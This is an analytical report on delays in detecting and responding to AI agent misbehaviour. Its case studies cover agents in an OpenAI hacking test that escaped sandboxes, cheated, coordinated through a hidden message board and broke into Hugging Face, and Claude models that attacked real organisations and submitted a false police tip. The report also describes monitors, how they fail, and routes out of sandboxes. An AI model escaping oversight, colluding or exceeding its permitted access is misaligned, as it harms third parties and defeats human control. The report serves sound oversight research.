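Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is more basic than the number of alerts, because an agent produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can properly review them. The person in charge has to follow the plan, judge each request for approval as an expert would and foresee the consequences, often while doing their own work. Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Over time, people who hand their work to agents may lose the skills they need to judge it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve rather than work that is correct.

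The evidence for reviewer overload is stronger than the evidence for lost skills. Some of the research on lost skills covers other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and doesn't show how months of overseeing agents affect a reviewer. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved within a single session, so practice with feedback can make people better at oversight, at least briefly.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. A second objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but warn that explanations can increase trust without improving judgement. Consistent with this, the interface tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raised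 confidence but not the number of errors found. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

The survey of deployed agents suggests that companies can limit how much people have to review. They can stop an agent after a few steps, let software check whatever needs no judgement, or have people review a finished batch of changes together. Fast responses are often unnecessary. In 66% of the deployed systems for which Pan and colleagues had an answer, users could wait minutes or longer for a response.

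Reviewers can also check a sample of answers. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a language model to score each answer, then send experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a reviewer sees one answer in ten and recognises 39% of the errors in those answers. The reviewer then has about a 4% chance of catching any single error. A fault that affects every answer would last for about 26 answers on average before being detected, if each review had an independent chance of exposing it. Sampling therefore suits persistent faults much better than rare, serious mistakes. If reviewers rely on generic checks that can't expose a fault, sampling might never detect it.

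Tiered alerts help when a monitor can identify the urgent ones. In the queue with 11 alerts an hour, suppose one of them is urgent and goes to the front. It gets a verdict in about 10 minutes instead of 60, while the other ten wait about 65 minutes. This is a very good trade if the monitor labels the alerts correctly, but an emergency mislabeled into the lower tier waits slightly longer than it would without tiers.

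A company can also pause an agent automatically at each alarm until the reviewer decides. The agent then loses working time during the wait instead of doing more harm. With the monitor at its more sensitive setting, about 11 of the 1,000 agents would be idle at any moment, compared with one at the other setting. A company that could spare ten more idle agents might well choose the more sensitive setting, because it would stop real errors six minutes sooner. Pausing works less well if stopping halfway is harmful, and it can't help if the reviewer wrongly lets the agent continue.

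Mitchell and colleagues recommend requiring explicit verification before an agent takes an action that is hard to undo. Under that requirement, the reviewer's error rate matters more than their speed.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. A missed error could prompt a break, a change of reviewer or more training. Since the company knows when each planted error appeared, it can measure the share that reviewers catch and how long they take. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, though they acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

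Planted errors also take up reviewers' time. Planting one an hour would lengthen the average wait in the example from 10 to 12 minutes at an ARL of 10,000 steps. At an ARL of 5,455, the reviewer would get 12 alerts an hour, and the queue would grow without limit.

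## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: several alarms before a response

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline. Staff or monitoring tools had detected agents misbehaving at least three times before the attack, and each time testing continued or soon resumed.

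Most of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without open internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck often looked for ways to cheat. They exchanged messages through an internal server that supplied software packages, and later attacked Hugging Face to get information that might help them pass.

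| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message on the package server, during training | No alert reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this date, an internal team saw messages and disallowed internet access |
| 26 June | Took administrator control of the server | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
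| 4 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | After an alert on 5 July, staff took the server offline, fixed the known weakness and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | – | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began to stop ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
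| 20 July | – | Staff linked the activity to Hugging Face, told the company and began wider containment |

All times here are in UTC.

### Eight days or 54

OpenAI's delay depends on when the clock starts. These figures all run to 19 July, the date of the first alert that led to a lasting stop:

| Start of the clock | Delay | Reason to start there |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | 8 days | Agents first broke into Hugging Face |
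| 8 July | 11 days | The activity that led to the attack began |
| 27 June | 22 days | OpenAI's own tool had raised an alert |
| 26 May | 54 days | Staff had seen agents on the internet without permission |

The 8 and 11 days are detection delays, and the 22 days are a response delay. The 54 days are also almost entirely response delay, because a team saw the internet access at about the time it began.

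The end point for measuring the delay is also debatable. Measuring to 20 July, when OpenAI began wider containment, adds one day to every figure, and measuring to 25 July, when the company stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, adds six days.

Different agents were involved in the May activity, but it probably influenced the later ones. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI started training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, and that model could read messages left by earlier agents. OpenAI confirms that the agents behind the new message board had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. 26 May is therefore a fairer onset for judging OpenAI's oversight as a whole, although 8 July is more natural for the attack itself.

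Even the eight-day figure makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, according to the Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That left about 58 hours in which an alarm could have limited the harm. OpenAI's alert came almost six days after the attack had ended and concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, so by the window measure its monitors missed the attack on Hugging Face altogether.

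### Why the June alert would count as a success

The agents took administrator control of the package server at 20:15 on 26 June, and the security tool raised its alert the next day, so the detection delay was at most 28 hours. The alert would count as a success under a measure that ended at the first alarm. It would also count as a success under recall, because the tool caught a real problem.

Staff also diagnosed much of the problem correctly, tracing the alert to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. Yet they advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The network scanning that triggered the alert may have looked like normal work for agents in a hacking test. But a secret message board wasn't part of the test, so staff had found stronger evidence than the alert itself.

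Staff responded much faster to the alert on 5 July, taking the server offline the same day. They repaired the weakness that the agents had used, but the leaders in charge didn't appreciate the importance of the message board that on-call staff had found eight days earlier. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. Response delay should be measured until the agents' misbehaviour stops for good, because if it were measured only until the server went offline, this response would count as a success too.

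Even on 19 July, when the alert led to a lasting stop, more than five and a half hours passed before staff began stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

An error rate could have revealed the problem in June if it had counted the staff's mistakes as well as the tool's. If oversight is judged on the decision whether to stop the agents, the 27 June decision was a miss. Only the last of the four warnings between May and July led to a lasting stop. OpenAI could have found such misses, without working out when any error began, by having a second team review alerts that on-call staff had dismissed. That review wouldn't have shown how much delay each miss caused.

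Stopping the June evaluation might not have prevented the attack, because the runs that attacked Hugging Face started later and the agents reached the internet through a different weakness. OpenAI would also have had to hold back new runs until it understood why agents kept leaving their sandboxes. It had 14 days to do this between the June alert and the first break-in at Hugging Face. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

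### How soon Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents took their last action on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. Detection therefore probably came that Monday, between 43 and 58 hours after the agents first extracted secrets. OpenAI's alert came 199 hours after that first extraction.

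Hugging Face was much quicker than OpenAI, and it also ended the attack. But its task was easier in one respect, because any outsider who runs commands on its servers is an intruder, whereas OpenAI's staff had to recognise misbehaviour among agents that had been told to hack something. Unlike Hugging Face, though, OpenAI had three earlier warnings and could read the agents' written reasoning.

Hugging Face lost time in a similar way to OpenAI. Several of its security tools picked up signs of the attack while it was under way, but noze recounts that the system didn't raise the priority of those alerts or connect them. Hugging Face says a language model that sorts its security alerts eventually connected them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. Failed attempts often leave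 traces too, so a monitor that added up weak signals might have raised an alarm sooner.

The weekend probably contributed to the delay, since about two-thirds of the actions took place on Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face now aims to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Neither company acted fast enough to keep up with the attack. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of servers. An alarm on the Monday came too late to prevent the takeover, though it could limit further theft.

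OpenAI took another week to learn that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it got in touch again about Hugging Face credentials that its investigation had found. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

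### Scale, pace and an outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

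That averages roughly 550 an hour. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person about eight days without a break. On the busiest day of the attack, the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. People could not have followed this activity as it happened, so early detection depended on software that could pick out the few messages that mattered.

The investigation provides independent evidence of what the agents did and when, but the dates of the warnings in May, June and July, and the account of how staff reacted, come only from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues were limited to a period that OpenAI had defined, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. They also didn't see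 OpenAI's report before its publication.

The volume of material was another limit. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they say those agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

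### What OpenAI's replay can show

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, if it had been running. The system is a chain-of-thought monitor, which reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

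The claim is plausible because many agents described their actions openly in their reasoning. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token." A sentence like that gives a monitor strong evidence, so the monitor would hardly need to add up signals over many steps. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, also argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the behaviour, and that signs of it during training were not well hidden.

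"More than a day before" is the time from the page to the break-in, not from onset to the page. Any page before 04:38 on 10 July would fit the claim. If the onset was the internet access on 8 July, the detection delay could have been up to about 52 hours, which would still be much shorter than 11 days.

Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives a false-alarm rate for the replay. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs in its investigation. At one false page per 10,000 runs, a monitor would produce 100 false pages per million runs. At one per 100, it would produce 10,000 per million, and the backlog could delay reviewers' response to a real page. The replay result would be the same at either rate. False alarms seem most likely in cybersecurity tests, because agents there have good reasons to write about attacks.

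OpenAI acknowledges that during its investigation it improved the monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. It is therefore unclear whether the version available in early July would have done as well. A better test would run the monitor unchanged on new evaluations, both healthy and faulty, as Dubey did with the fixed rules, and measure false pages per thousand healthy runs as well as the delay from onset.

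The replay also doesn't show how staff would have responded to the page. In June, a real alert reached staff 14 days before the break-in, but it didn't prevent the attack. If staff had responded to a page on 9 July as they did on 19 July, they would have begun to stop the runs within hours, well before the break-in. If they had responded as they did in June, the extra day would have made no difference.

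### The 30-minute targets

OpenAI has since set two targets for limiting delay. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity "is surfaced". The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The first target doesn't limit detection delay measured from onset. If the clock starts when the monitor surfaces the activity, a monitor could take three days to surface it and still meet the target. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* later described a stricter target, an alert within 30 minutes of the concerning activity itself. The new monitoring it describes samples every token and adds roughly 20% to computing costs. OpenAI requires this monitoring for its most capable training runs.

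The second target limits the response delay and changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to continue, and they couldn't have done so because the agents were using the server to communicate. The rule would probably have stopped the June evaluation if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI is also working on ways to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page.

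Together, the targets allow about an hour between surfacing and a pause. That is short compared with a takeover that lasted 13 hours, but too long to prevent some kinds of harm. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the message board 26 minutes after they first extracted secrets. Even an instant alarm would not have protected those credentials if staff had taken the full 30 minutes to pause the agents.

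To prevent harm that fast, OpenAI would need to block the action in advance. It already offers customers of its coding product a second model that reviews risky actions before they go ahead. OpenAI tested this reviewer on a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These tests are preliminary, and OpenAI again doesn't report how often the reviewer wrongly flags actions.

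OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures on how often it meets either target. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* also treats the effect of the changes as unproven. A useful report would give the share of severe alerts that led to a pause within 30 minutes and the number of unnecessary pauses. It would also need to estimate how many serious errors the monitor missed, because those don't count against either target.

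### Whether better detection would have been enough

Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that the main failure was in how OpenAI handled what it knew. Different teams, Singh writes, saw the same activity as different problems. A researcher might see odd behaviour in a transcript, a security tool might flag suspicious use of credentials, and an engineer might see a server fail. Each problem calls for a different response, and none shows what the agents were doing together. More monitoring or more reviewers would not fix this unless their findings reached someone with the authority to stop the whole evaluation.

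Singh is also concerned that OpenAI repaired the failed server and resumed its evaluations as if the server had been the whole problem. Singh compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers repeatedly judged technical problems to be manageable, and each decision to go ahead made the next one easier to justify. Singh proposes that a safety team review the findings of both research and security staff before work resumes. The team could refuse a restart, and the company would have to record its reasons for any decision to go ahead.

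The timeline supports much of this argument. OpenAI had the information in May and June, but it either didn't reach the people who could stop the work or didn't persuade them. An outside investigator couldn't check this because the agreed scope excluded it. Singh therefore wants independent evaluators to be able to examine company decisions as well as agents' behaviour.

A delay measure can address part of the criticism if it covers the whole organisation. It would run from when any team or tool first detected the misbehaviour until somebody stopped it for good, without restarting when another team took over or staff closed an alert. By that measure, OpenAI's response delay was about 54 days, and a breakdown by stage would show that most of it came after staff had evidence of a problem. A company could also track how long a warning takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the work.

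Such a clock is much better for judging past decisions than for making new ones, because a company learns that a dismissed alert was real only from later events or a second review. It also can't establish who should have the authority to stop an evaluation. And pressure to be fast could encourage the hasty restarts that Singh criticises. In July, OpenAI took the server offline on the day of the alert but had its evaluations running again two days later, which gave the agents another chance to reach the internet.

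## Anthropic's searches of past transcripts: delays found only afterwards

OpenAI's staff received alarms and let the agents continue, but at Anthropic, which develops Claude, nobody received an alarm when agents broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic learned of the break-ins months later by searching old transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude had to break into a fictional target. Anthropic began the search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Claude's instructions ruled out internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had left a connection open by mistake. In six runs, Claude attacked real organisations. In the most serious case, it reached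 a database with several hundred rows of live data.

The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

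In a milder case on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The tip had gone to spam and never reached detectives. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable.

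### How long each incident went unnoticed

Anthropic gave only the month for some events, so two of the delays are ranges:

| Incident | Onset | Found | Detection delay | From finding to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the three found in July | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | 3 days or more |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 182 to 242 days | 39 days at most |
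| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 9 days |

For the false tip, the two delays add up to 81 days, closer to three months than two.

These delays depend mainly on when Anthropic decided to look. Once it started, it found the first three incidents in a day. The same search would have found a break-in on 20 July after four days and one in mid-April after about 100, even if both were equally easy to spot. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

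The searches could not have limited the harm from the runs they found, because each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work and ended long before anyone read the transcript. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed anything. The one fast response came from PyPI, a public library of Python software to which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

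Earlier detection could still have prevented later incidents. All four break-ins came from the same partner's test environments, and the January run reached the internet by the same route as one of the later runs. If Anthropic had found the January run within a few weeks, it could have checked the partner's other tests before April.

Anthropic responded quickly once it had evidence. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, after finding transcripts that suggested internet access but before confirming a break-in. Understanding the incidents took longer. On 30 July, the company described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had written that it thought the targets were simulated. By 9 September, it had concluded that two of the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Detection delay doesn't include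 those extra weeks if it is measured only until someone finds the error.

The false tip is harder to classify as an error. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A monitor that checked each action against those instructions might have let the tip through, however fast it was. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) categorizes the tip as a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted, and says that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

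### What the monitors would have caught

Anthropic replayed transcripts from the incidents through several monitors. It reports these results:

- Its new live monitors, which block an action before it runs, catch such behaviour reliably.
- The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks would have blocked all three of the incidents found in July.
- The classifier that checks actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three.
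- Its newer monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others.

The customer classifiers' perfect score is little evidence of their value in these tests. They flag the instructions for a hacking exercise before the agent has done anything, so they would presumably stop healthy runs too. Anthropic doesn't use them or the Claude Code classifier in cybersecurity evaluations because both flag too much.

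For the live monitors, the Anthropic assessment gives neither a false-alarm rate nor the time of the first alarm after onset.

After the false tip, Anthropic switched off live web access for all internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), monitoring must "reliably catch behaviors like these" before access is restored. To make that condition testable, Anthropic would have to say what share of such actions the monitoring must catch, and at what false-alarm rate. When the action is submitting a form, the monitoring must also catch it before Claude presses "submit".

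### Why the known delays are too short

A company can calculate a detection delay only for errors it has found. Errors that take a long time to find are less likely to be in its records yet, so the average delay in those records is shorter than the true average.

Suppose an agent makes two errors a day. The company finds one of them after 2 days and the other after 90, so the true mean delay is 46 days. By the end of day 100 there have been 200 errors. The company has found 98 of the quick ones but only 10 of the slow ones, those from the first ten days. Their average delay is:

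(98 × 2 + 10 × 90) ÷ 108 ≈ 10 days

The average then rises as the slow errors come to light, although the oversight hasn't changed:

| Day | Quick errors found | Slow errors found | Average delay of the errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 10 | 10 days |
| 200 | 198 | 110 | 33 days |
| 365 | 363 | 275 | 40 days |

A manager who saw only the last column would think monitoring was getting worse. If a company started a new record every quarter, its detection would always appear quick.

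Switching to an error rate doesn't help. On day 100 the company has found 108 of 200 errors, a recall of 54%, but it doesn't know about the other 92. If it calculated recall from its own records, it would get 100%. The share of errors caught within a given time has the same problem, because its denominator is also the total number of errors, which the company doesn't know.

Anthropic's four break-ins are too few to give a useful average delay. The wider search found all four again, which is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. If both searches relied on similar clues, they could also have missed the same incidents.

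### Survival curves and corrections for missing errors

Open cases and undiscovered errors both leave the records incomplete, but they need different treatment. The delay in an open case is censored, meaning that only its minimum length is known. For example, on 30 July Anthropic was still trying to contact one of the three organisations, so that notification would take at least six days from discovery. Undiscovered errors are missing from the records entirely, which statisticians call truncation.

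A survival curve handles censored delays. Suppose staff have confirmed five incidents. They contained three of them after 1, 3 and 6 days, and the other two are still open after 2 and 8 days. The average for the closed cases is 3.3 days. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, also uses the open cases for as long as staff have followed them:

| Day | Cases known to have lasted this long | Closed that day | Estimated share still open afterwards |
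|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |

The estimated median is therefore 6 days, twice the median of the closed cases. The method assumes that an open case is no harder to resolve than others that have lasted as long. If staff deal with the easy cases first, the curve will underestimate how long cases take.

Survival curves can't correct for errors nobody has found, because they don't appear among the open cases. One correction for truncation gives more weight to the kinds of error likely to be missing. In the example with two errors a day, the records on day 100 contain 98% of the quick errors and 10% of the slow ones. Dividing each count by its percentage gives 98 ÷ 0.98 = 100 quick errors and 10 ÷ 0.10 = 100 slow ones, which brings the mean delay back to 46 days.

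This correction works only if the company knows how errors arrive over time and the delays haven't changed. In practice, agents get updates and their workload grows. The correction also can't account for a kind of error that takes longer to find than the period the records cover. If the agent made a third error each day that took 150 days to find, the records on day 100 would look the same, but the true mean would be 81 days.

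A search like Anthropic's violates the assumption about delays, because many old errors are found on the same day. A company should report errors found by a special search separately from those its routine monitoring caught. Otherwise, searching harder will make its average delay seem to get worse.

### Random audits

Auditors can read randomly chosen transcripts to find errors that raised no alarm and estimate how many the monitors missed. This works even if the error rate varies, as long as the reviewers recognise an error when they read the transcript. The audit should also include alerts that staff dismissed. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use for longer.

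Random audits are a poor way to find rare incidents. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six of them. A random audit of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to audit 39% of the runs, or about 55,000.

A clean audit also leaves a lot of uncertainty when the total is very large. The wider search set aside about 472 million transcripts after the automatic scan. If Anthropic reviewed a random 10,000 of these and found no serious incidents, it could be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of them contained one, which would still allow for about 140,000 transcripts with serious incidents.

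### Planted errors and drills

When a company plants an error, it knows when the error began. If nobody finds the error, the company still knows that the detection delay is longer than the time observed so far. It can therefore treat the delay as censored rather than as missing data, and include it in a survival curve.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a company plants 50 errors and its monitors find 30 of them within a month, a recall of 60%. In the same month, they also find 12 real errors that began that month. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 real errors, and about eight are still undetected.

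That is a strong assumption. Planted faults in benchmarks can be much easier to spot than natural ones, and a company can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Anthropic says it had never tested Claude on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted scope. That is roughly the situation that led to the break-ins. Reviewers must also be unable to tell which errors are planted, or they may pay more attention to those errors.

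Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked outside organisations to run a drill before they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The organisation tells the model to try to escape from its sandbox, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model succeeds, it should stop and report the escape.

The drills mainly test the sandbox, but they could also test monitoring. Anthropic also asks these organisations to run a real-time monitor that alerts a person and ends any run that goes outside its permitted scope. During a drill, the organisations could record when the escape attempt began, when the monitor raised an alarm and when the run ended. They could measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary runs of the same evaluation. Anthropic hasn't published such figures, so its replays of real incidents are the closest it has come to testing its monitors on errors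 with a known onset. Unlike planted errors, these incidents actually happened, but there are very few of them.

### When the legal clocks start

Some laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to the authorities, but the deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident rather than from onset:

| Law | Deadline | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
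| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident or determines that it occurred |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days in most cases | The provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No fixed number of days |

Some emergencies have shorter limits. California allows 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For high-risk systems, the EU allows 10 days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

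The wording of a reporting deadline matters when staff dismiss an alert. Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the reporting period began when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December with agreed amendments, her office described the limit as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. If a monitor flags a real incident on 1 March, staff wrongly dismiss the alert, and a second team confirms the incident on 1 June, a report due 72 hours after the determination is due on 4 June. If the period instead began when the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief, the report might already be three months late by then.

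A developer that detects an incident late can therefore still report it on time. Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine days after discovering it. If the tip had been reportable and Anthropic had also told state authorities that day, it would have met California's deadline with six days to spare but missed a 72-hour deadline by six days. The 72 days before discovery wouldn't have counted toward either deadline.

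Anthropic's incidents probably weren't reportable under SB 53. A false tip that went to spam doesn't meet the law's definition, which covers only certain incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A reporting deadline can reasonably run from discovery, since nobody can report an incident they don't know about. If the deadline had run from onset, Anthropic would have been late as soon as it found the January break-in, which might have discouraged it from searching. But a deadline that runs from discovery gives developers no reason to search sooner, and a developer that never searches may never have anything to report. To make developers search, regulators would need a separate requirement, such as a maximum interval between reviews of high-risk transcripts.

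California's reports could at least reveal long detection delays, because they must include the date of the incident. If a developer meets the 15-day deadline, the time from the incident to the report is at most 15 days longer than the detection delay. For example, if it reported a 1 March incident on 1 September, it took between 169 and 184 days to discover the incident.
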